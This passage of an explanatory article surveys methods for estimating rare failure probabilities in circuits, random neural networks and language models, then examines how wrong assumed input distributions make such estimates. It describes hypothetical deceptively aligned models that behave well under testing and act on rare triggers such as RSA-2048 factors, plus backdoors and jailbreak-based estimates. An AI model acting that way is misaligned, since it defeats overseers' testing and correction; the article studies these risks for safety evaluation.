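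The number of trials doesn't depend on how rare failure is. The most likely term has probability at least S/m, and p is at least as large, so each trial succeeds with probability at least 1/m. Reaching a 10% standard error therefore takes at most about 100m trials. With 50 terms of 30 bits each, p lies between 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would need at least two billion runs, while Karp–Luby needs at most 4,900. The method also works when the bits are independent but not fair, as is usual for parts that rarely break.

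Karp–Luby is a form of importance sampling that can't miss a failure region, because the formula lists them all. The analyst can rewrite any circuit as such a formula, but the list may become exponentially long, which removes the advantage.

### Estimating without finding a failure

It may be possible to estimate how common failing inputs are even when no one can find one. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but no one knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

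Suppose the inputs are random strings of 128 bits and failure means a hash that begins with 100 zeros. Finding a failing input would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 40,000 years at a billion billion attempts a second. Importance sampling doesn't help, because nothing in the input indicates which way to shift the distribution. Splitting doesn't help, because changing one bit of an input whose hash begins with 50 zeros gives an unrelated hash. But an analyst who treats the hash as 256 fair coin tosses immediately gets a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. On that assumption, about 268 million of the possible inputs fail, with chance variation of under a hundredth of a percent.

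The estimate depends entirely on assuming that the hash behaves randomly with respect to the failure. Suppose failure instead means matching one particular 256-bit value stored in the program. The same reasoning gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, but the true probability is almost certainly zero, because there are far too few 128-bit inputs for one to match by chance. If the programmer produced the stored value by hashing an input, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹²⁸. An analyst reading the program cannot practically tell these cases apart. Hilton makes a similar point about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has put in a model to make it misbehave. An estimator may need someone to point out the hidden structure before it can give the right probability.

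### Wide neural networks with random weights

Neural networks with random weights have no hidden structure of this kind, so they are a natural place to try estimation without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network. Each layer has a width of n units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the actual weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs.

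The algorithm carries a summary of the distribution of values from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. In the first layer, each weighted sum is exactly normal. If its variance is 2, ReLU turns it into a quantity with mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. The next layer adds many such quantities with random weights, so its sums are close to normal, and closer in wider networks. To correct for the remaining error, the algorithm tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from normality. Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error that shrinks as 1/nᴷ.

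For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments use ReLU. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in running time, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

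Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by making the last hidden layer output only whether each value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about six million runs for that accuracy. The algorithm outperformed the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

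This result depends on the random weights as much as on the normal inputs. Wu and colleagues write that their method "only has good guarantees for networks at initialization", before any training. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. Its researchers hope to supply this information as "advice" that they update with each step of training. No algorithm can be fast and accurate for rare events in every network unless satisfiability is easy to solve, because someone who chooses the weights can make a network simulate a Boolean circuit. Tests on small trained language models have so far used other methods.

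Depth is a problem even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. ARC has since opened a public contest to find better algorithms, which it expects won't use sampling. The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. That lowers L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks where ARC's algorithm had beaten sampling.

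## What has been achieved for rare outputs of language models?

Language models trained on real text have the learned structure that random networks lack. Most attempts to measure their rare failures start from a task called low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it for a model M, an input distribution D that someone has specified exactly, and a yes-or-no test C of the model's output. The task is to estimate

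P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

at a reasonable cost, even when the probability is too small for plain sampling to detect. The risk model is M followed by C, and a failure is any output for which C returns 1.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why ARC wants such estimates, using the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. The developers' detector has a reasonable chance of recognising such actions, but it costs too much to run on every suggestion once the assistant is in use. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that produce harmful suggestions and developers train the assistant to stop producing them on those inputs. Once such inputs are very rare, the testers stop finding them. Users may still come across them, because they try inputs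 the testers never considered and some deliberately search for harmful ones.

Deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it detects a test, is a particularly dangerous case. Even a model that is very good at detecting tests will probably make an occasional mistake. If it mistakes one test in a trillion for a real opportunity, testers won't see it happen, but a good estimator could still detect the risk. ARC argues that a rough estimate would be enough, because catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless model to produce by accident. But if the detector for catastrophic actions wrongly flags one harmless suggestion in a billion, a deceptive model that misbehaves on one input in a trillion will get much the same estimate as a harmless one.

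Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs that the sampler has found. An estimator that doesn't have to find failures might also help remove failures that no tester can find.

### Single tokens and independent inputs

Wu and Hilton chose a very simple version of the task. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the output depended only on the input. They counted an output as a "failure" if it was one particular target token, which they picked at random and not for any harm it might do.

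The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each input had between 21 and 34 tokens, and apart from some fixed wording, Wu and Hilton drew every token independently of the others. Their eight distributions used:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised words from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
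- "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- a word game of the form "A for American R for Return", with random words filled in

To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and distribution, except that the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a target with probability 10⁻⁷. The estimates from the 2³² inputs also have sampling error. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly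 50%.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, so they have to find inputs that produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common at each position. It gives each possible token a score s based on the model's gradients, which measure how the target's logit responds to small changes in the input. The token's new probability is proportional to p × e^(s/T), where p is its original probability and T controls the strength of the shift. With T = 1, the probability of a token with a score of 2 rises about 7.4-fold relative to that of a token with a score of 0. The scores and the sampled inputs depend on each other, so ITGIS updates both over 256 rounds of 256 inputs.

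ITGIS can't favour a combination of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end of an input. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it favours whole inputs according to the target's logit. It proposes changing one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it proposes changes from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training.

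The other two methods run the model on ordinary samples from D and extrapolate from its internal numbers. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, then fits a bell-curve formula to estimate how often that gap would disappear. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. It splits each sample's activations into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. Because it treats the two parts as independent, it can pair every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then reports the share of these that would produce the target, using a sorting step to avoid checking every pair.

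The gain from QLD depends on how much each of the two parts contributes. In an idealised case where both are normal and contribute equally, detecting a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, recombining them has no benefit.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to true probabilities. They compared the methods with the best single estimate for all targets, which stands in for plain sampling.

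| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, both importance-sampling methods outperformed QLD, and GLD was barely better than predicting a constant. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the word game, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS and 2.50 for the constant, but ITGIS did better than MHIS on Spanish.

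Wu and Hilton also measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which makes them easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, the root-mean-square error corresponds to a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant. These figures somewhat understate the error to expect in practice, because fitting the adjustment curve requires already knowing some true probabilities.

More samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's independence assumption is poor. ARC gives a simple example of how such an assumption can fail inside a network. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that can't analyze the function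 treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of a match as one half.

### The cost of assuming independent tokens

ARC calls the use of independent tokens "a pretty restrictive choice". ITGIS requires independent tokens by definition, while MHIS uses them for convenience because they make the proposed changes easy to sample. QLD and GLD require only samples from the input distribution, so they could work unchanged on ordinary prose.

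In ordinary text, each word depends on the words around it, and prompts vary in length. A distribution with independent tokens and a fixed length gives almost no probability to sentences that a user might type. The model's failure probability under this distribution mostly reflects how it responds to strings such as "invent School not found from". The model could be much safer or much less safe on those strings than on real prompts.

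Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a second language model as the input distribution, which would require changes to some of the methods. They also acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could block it. The behaviours that matter more are likely to involve long answers or a series of actions. The task definition already allows for such failures, because the test C can itself be a language model. For example, a failure could be any answer that GPT-4 judges to contain buggy code.

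### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) keeps the same models, restricted input distributions and range of probabilities. Its main change is to apply splitting to the model's activations instead of its text. Activations can change by much smaller amounts than text, which can only change by whole tokens, so it is easier to advance through the intermediate score thresholds. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.

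The method fits a distribution to the activations of sampled inputs and runs the splitting procedure on that distribution. It doesn't need to find a text that produces the target, but its estimate depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu removed the correlations between coordinates, treated the coordinates as independent and fitted a Student's t distribution to each one. In their tuning tests, normal distributions had a median loss about five times as high. The fitted distribution may include activations that no text would produce. On hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails.

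They also introduced a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it doesn't need Wu and Hilton's adjustment. A setting α controls how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the score is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, and the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one.

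The ranking of methods depends on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had partly hidden this weakness by replacing each zero with a fitted constant.

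Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. That is reasonable when choosing among estimators, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. QLD can still underestimate the probability of the token the auditor cares about, and the auditor would have no way of knowing.

### Whole answers to a fixed prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and study the randomness in the answer. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many answers. Fixing the prompt reduces the input distribution to a single input, so the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about what users write. She also knows the distribution of answers exactly, because the probability of an answer is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens. However, the result applies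 only to that prompt.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. It studies how often the model writes a continuation that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula, and how often it writes one with an extremely high or low probability. The paper multiplies the probability of each continuation by e^(−λφ), where φ is the measured quantity and λ sets the direction and strength of the shift. If φ is the difficulty score and λ is −0.5, the multiplier is about 150 times larger for a continuation that scores ten points higher.

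To sample from the shifted distribution, Dorman and colleagues cut a continuation at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. They repeat this for several values of λ and combine the samples with a method from computational chemistry, which recovers the probabilities under the original model. They say that plain sampling is the only method directly comparable with theirs for whole answers. They chose a small model because they could generate millions of samples from it with limited computing resources, whereas sampling a commercial model would take far more resources.

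Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then draw samples from this version for importance sampling, which takes roughly 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

That saving is small compared with the factor of about 600,000 for a single normal input with a threshold of 5. One likely reason is the length of the answers. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so even if each ratio is 5% above 1, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000. As with any importance sampling, the estimate can also miss kinds of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

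Converting results for single prompts into a failure rate for a deployed model requires knowing how often users send each prompt. Dorman and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set for Anthropic's Claude models. This method accounts for a larger number of prompts, but it doesn't predict what happens if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

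### Choosing the share of hostile users

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, treat part of this uncertainty as a setting. They estimate the probability of a safety violation in each turn of conversation when a fraction η of users are hostile and the rest are ordinary. If a hostile user's turn leads to a violation with probability a and an ordinary user's with probability b, the overall probability is

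ηa + (1 − η)b.

Suppose a is 10%, b is one in a million and η is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁴, and hostile users account for 99% of it. An analyst who knows only that η is at most one in a thousand can use that value to get an upper bound on the overall probability, because the probability increases with η when a is larger than b.

The method is a form of splitting that uses activations from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether conversations are safe. Wang and colleagues score how closely the activations resemble those from known jailbreaks, instead of designing a measure of closeness to failure by hand. A high score doesn't always mean a violation, so they correct the result with labelled examples. If a high score has probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, 90% of high-scoring cases are violations, and 60% of violations score high, the corrected probability of a violation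 is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.9/0.6 = 3 × 10⁻⁴.

For η of 10⁻³ or more, the estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. The reference probabilities were themselves uncertain by an average of about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%. On a second style of attack, the average difference was 2.9%, but only after the researchers had refitted the correction. Even with η set, hostile users must therefore also be restricted to attacks similar to the labelled examples. A new kind of attack could change both a and the correction even if η stayed the same.

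Wang and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee that limits overestimation. If the estimates at each stage are not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the true probability. The guarantee doesn't rule out estimates that are far too low, which are more dangerous in a safety assessment.

### Which distribution should the estimate use?

A developer who fears deceptive alignment doesn't know which input would trigger the harmful behaviour. ARC proposes a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. A sufficiently good estimator could then detect a harmful response to any of them. However, covering every input this way requires estimating far smaller probabilities.

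ARC offers two rough ideas for building such a distribution. One is to add noise to the training data. With enough noise, the data's distribution becomes uniform over all inputs, which includes every possible trigger but consists almost entirely of nonsense. Any particular 25-token input would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ with the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models. The other idea is to treat the testers' procedure as the distribution. If they use an AI system to rewrite prompts at random, the developer could estimate the chance that the procedure produces a failing prompt, instead of running it until one appears.

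In either case, the result is a probability under the constructed distribution, which may be very different from the failure rate in use. David Matolcsi, who spent about a year on ARC's theoretical research, is pessimistic about estimating that rate. He imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears only twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher.

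The sample would probably reveal a perfect correlation, but it could easily miss a weaker one. If one in ten extremely unkind prompts also has the other two properties, the probability of all three is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is still 2.5 million times the figure you get by assuming independence, but 10,000 samples would contain no example about 82% of the time. Studying the model more closely wouldn't necessarily help, because the correlation is a fact about what people write.

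By Matolcsi's account, ARC accepts that it can't recover such correlations in general. ARC wants the estimator to find a correlation if training has encoded it in the model's weights, but otherwise doesn't need the estimator to do better than the model. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the method much less useful for ordinary misbehaviour. A chatbot that occasionally turns hostile probably doesn't encode how often real users will provoke it.

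His second objection, which uses an example from Paul Christiano, whose research agenda ARC pursues, applies even to a very wide distribution. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are too hard for today's computers to find. A deceptive model could behave well until someone shows it the two primes. It wouldn't need to know them in advance, because it could check them with a single multiplication. The developers can't include the primes in their distribution except by chance, and a random guess at one of them has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being right. Even a perfect estimator would therefore return a vanishingly small probability of catastrophe. Training the model to reduce that probability would probably have no effect, because the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

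ARC similarly concedes in its own proposal that testers will miss a trigger they don't know about or can't construct. It hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system". If the model has learned that it will one day meet a certain input, the estimator should account for that, even if no one can write the input down. Matolcsi reports that ARC expects to need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation for this, but he knows of no proposed solution. Mechanistic anomaly detection, an alternative, looks for outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. It avoids this problem because it can examine the model's response when the trigger arrives.

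ARC bases its argument that its aim is achievable on how the model was produced. Suppose a model fails whenever its input satisfies a logical formula made of 100 conditions, each involving three different variables. A random input satisfies one such condition with probability 7/8. If the formula was chosen at random, a sensible estimate of the failure probability is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, although the true value for that formula may be hard to compute. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this estimate is much too low. But the information available during training was enough to make that selection with a known amount of computation, so ARC hopes that a parallel process can use the same information and a similar amount of computation to correct the estimate.

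Matolcsi describes two senses of "knowing as much as the model". The first refers to probabilities implicit in the weights as a result of training, and he writes that he still can't explain this sense despite trying hard to understand the phrase. The second refers to the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger when planning. Extracting that probability would be valuable, but he regards this as the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and he doesn't see how following distributions through a network would help solve it.

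He also doubts that the methods will work even when the input distribution is completely known. Suppose someone picks ten words independently and uniformly from an English dictionary and gives them to ChatGPT. How likely is ChatGPT to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you"? An answer could reach that ending in so many ways that he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities. The sampling methods for whole answers address this kind of question one prompt at a time, but here the number of possible prompts is enormous. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

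Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. One system would propose distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and training would lower the estimate on each. The estimates wouldn't have to match real failure rates, so the real distribution of prompts would matter less. The estimator would still have to be reliable on the proposed distributions, because training could otherwise lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors and leave the harmful behaviour in place.

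## How wrong is the answer if the assumed distribution is slightly wrong?

Suppose an analyst has computed a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ under a reference distribution P₀, and the true distribution Q is close but not identical to P₀. The risk model is correct, so the same inputs fail and only their probabilities differ. The largest possible value of the true failure probability q depends on what "close" means.

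### Three measures of closeness

The total variation distance between the assumed distribution P₀ and the true distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance is 0.001, the true failure probability q is at most p + 0.001, where p is the failure probability computed under P₀. It reaches this limit if 0.001 of the probability moves from safe inputs under P₀ to failing inputs under Q. If p is 10⁻⁶, q can therefore be about 10⁻³, a thousand times the computed value.

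The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(Q(x)/P₀(x)) over inputs x drawn from Q, where Q(x) and P₀(x) are the two densities. It measures how much evidence a typical observation from Q provides against P₀. For a given q, the distribution with the smallest divergence multiplies the density of every failing input by q/p and the density of every other input by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Its divergence is

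q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 0.01, with p = 10⁻⁶, gives q ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³. The same divergence could raise a 50% probability to only 57%. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the analyst averages ln(P₀(x)/Q(x)) over P₀ instead, a limit of 0.01 allows q to reach about 1%.

A cap on the density ratio requires Q(x) ≤ cP₀(x) for every input x. Adding up both sides over the failing inputs gives q ≤ cp, so a cap of 10 limits q to 10⁻⁵.

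| Limit on the difference between Q and P₀ | Largest q if p = 10⁻⁶ | Largest q if p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| KL divergence of 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Density ratio of 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

### Why only the ratio cap keeps a rare event rare

Making the system a thousand times safer under P₀ has almost no effect on the worst case for total variation and only halves it for KL divergence. Total variation limits how much probability can move but not where it can go. KL divergence limits the average log ratio of true to assumed probability, and a very large ratio on a tiny share of the inputs barely changes that average. In the worst case above, failures are about 1,600 times more likely than the analyst thinks, but they make up only 0.16% of the inputs.

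To guarantee that q is below 10⁻⁵, the analyst would need the assumed and true distributions to have a total variation distance of at most 9 × 10⁻⁶ or a KL divergence of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. She would have to know the whole distribution about as precisely as the failure probability she is trying to find.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that bounds for rare events require control of every moment of the log density ratio, whereas KL divergence controls only its mean. They use Rényi divergences, a family of measures that depend on the average of some power of the density ratio. Suppose the average of the mth power under P₀ is at most 2. Failing inputs contribute at least p(q/p)ᵐ to that average, so

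q ≤ 2^(1/m) × p^(1 − 1/m).

With p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁻³ for m = 2, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ for m = 4 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for m = 10. As m increases, the condition approaches a cap on the ratio itself.

A cap on the density ratio is often hard to justify. Suppose P₀ is a standard normal distribution and failure means exceeding 4.75, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the failure probability is 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The density ratio is about 6.5 at the failure threshold, but it exceeds 5,000 at 10 and keeps growing, so no cap allows this small change. A KL limit of 0.01 does allow it, since the KL divergence is 0.0097, but the same limit also allows distributions with failure probabilities 200 times higher than 7.8 × 10⁻⁶.

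Birrell and colleagues call a cap "an untenable restriction in many cases" because it requires the true tail to shrink at least as fast as the assumed one. Their example is a model fitted to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. An engineer would want to test the possibility that early failures are more common than the fitted curve implies, but a cap rules out some of the most relevant alternative distributions.

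A cap is easier to defend if someone enforces it. For example, a program could prevent one language model from giving any token more than twice the probability that a trusted model gives it. But caps on successive steps multiply. Suppose failure requires all 20 coin tosses to come up heads, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ with fair coins. A cap of 2 on each toss allows the probability of heads to rise from 1/2 to 1, so failure can become certain. Over 100 steps, the combined cap is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping the combined cap at 10 would require a cap of about 1.023 on each step. KL divergences add instead of multiplying, but a divergence of 0.01 per step still adds up to 1 over 100 steps, which allows the probability of a 10⁻⁶ event to reach about 9.5%.

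### False independence

An assumed distribution can be correct for each input separately but wrong about how the inputs occur together. For example, a cooling system might have two pumps, either of which is enough to keep the plant safe. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on the same demand with probability 0.001², or 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flooded pump room or a maintenance mistake repeated on both. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They occur with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with probability 0.00095², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, 51 times the original estimate.

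By most measures, the two distributions are very close. Each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands, and the total variation distance between the joint distributions is about 0.0001. But the density ratio is 51 for the outcome that matters, both pumps failing, so a cap of 10 on that ratio would have excluded the common cause. An analyst who knows each pump's failure rate but nothing about their dependence can only say that the probability of both failing is at most 10⁻³, its value if the pumps always fail together.

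Adding a third pump makes the error worse. The independent calculation now gives 10⁻⁹, but if the common cause disables all three pumps, the true probability is still about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The calculated benefit of extra redundancy is almost entirely an effect of the assumption. (Matolcsi's example of correlated prompt properties involves the same mistake.)

Ordinary testing is slow to reveal the problem, because each pump is expected to fail about once in a thousand demands, but both are expected to fail together only about once in 20,000. For two pumps, the estimate that assumes independence is within a factor of two of the true value only if common causes account for at most about 0.1% of failures. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes directly, for example by checking whether the pumps share a power supply.

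### Tails fitted to data

Analysts often choose a family of distributions, fit it to a sample, and use the fitted curve to estimate probabilities beyond the largest observation. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, a paper for the Winter Simulation Conference, calculate how much data this saves if the family is correct. Their formulas give the following sample sizes for estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error:

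| Assumed family | Growth as p shrinks | Sufficient sample for p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (count the exceedances) | 1/p | 1.1 billion |
| Normal, known standard deviation | log(1/p) | 18,000 |
| Normal, unknown standard deviation | log²(1/p) | 190,000 |
| Exponential | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |
| Pareto, known minimum | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |

These numbers are conservative, and simulations needed smaller samples. The reduction in sample size is large because the analyst estimates only one or two parameters. Under an exponential distribution, for example, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−λx), where λ is the rate. If that chance is 10⁻⁶, then λx is 13.8, and a 1% error in λ changes the estimated probability by about 15%. The analyst therefore needs to estimate λ to within about 0.7%, which is possible with a moderately large sample. The Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, but the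 same reasoning applies because a single parameter determines how fast the tail falls.

Extreme value theory is meant to spare the analyst from choosing a family for the whole distribution. For a wide class of heavy-tailed distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The analyst fits this distribution to the largest observations and extrapolates to larger values.

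Ahn and colleagues found that extreme value theory needs far more data than the simpler families do. Even when the data came from an exact generalized Pareto distribution, a standard fitting method needed more samples than simple counting to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁶ or higher. In another test, the true distribution belonged to the right class but was not exactly generalized Pareto. With more than a billion samples, the estimate of a probability near 10⁻⁶ was still not within 10% of the true value at any threshold they tried. They warn that researchers commonly use extreme value theory for probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², where counting may be the most reliable option.

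Counting is often impossible, however, because nobody has a million observations. The analyst then has to choose a family of distributions, and that choice can affect the answer more than the data do. Ahn and colleagues describe a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2. The chance of exceeding 16.3 is 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ under a fitted normal distribution, but about 1,000 times higher, or roughly 0.4%, under a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data.

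More data will not correct a wrongly chosen family of distributions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that as data accumulate, a fitted normal model converges to the true mean and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the true tail. For example, suppose 99.9% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and 0.1% from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5. The combined standard deviation is 1.012, so the fitted model gives a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ for values of 5 or more. The true probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times higher. A sample of 1,000 observations has an 85% chance of containing no value of 5 or more, so it may give little sign of the error.

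The fund losses of August 2007 that Goldman Sachs attributed to "25-standard deviation moves" are a well-known case of a model with the wrong tail. Even if the true standard deviation was five times the estimate, making these five-standard-deviation moves, a normal distribution would produce such a loss only about once in 14,000 years of trading. The losses also came on successive days, which is evidence against independence, since three in a row would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ if the days were independent. More plausibly, daily moves had become much larger for a while, which a model with one fixed normal distribution and independent days does not allow for.

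### Can data correct the assumed distribution?

An analyst can consider many distributions instead of choosing one, and use data to decide between them. In Bayesian inference, she starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate distribution. She multiplies each of these by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

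When there are only a few possible outcomes, small mistakes in the assumed distribution have little effect on the answer. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands on heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten tosses. The chance that it is the unfair coin is about 91%, and miscounting the bag as 100 coins barely changes that figure.

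Continuous measurements can behave very differently. Suppose each reading lies between 0 and 1, and failure means a reading of 0.75 or more. The analyst assumes only that the mean reading, averaged over the prior, is 0.375. Before she sees any data, the expected failure probability is at most 0.5. After she takes very precise readings, its largest possible value is 1, whatever the readings are.

This happens because the assumption still allows priors that make the observed readings nearly impossible under every safe candidate. Removing the probability from a tiny interval around each reading barely changes a safe distribution as a whole, but it reduces the likelihood of the data almost to zero. If the dangerous candidates keep their probability in those intervals, nearly all the posterior probability falls on them.

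Owhadi and colleagues call this brittleness and prove it in a general form, under three main conditions:

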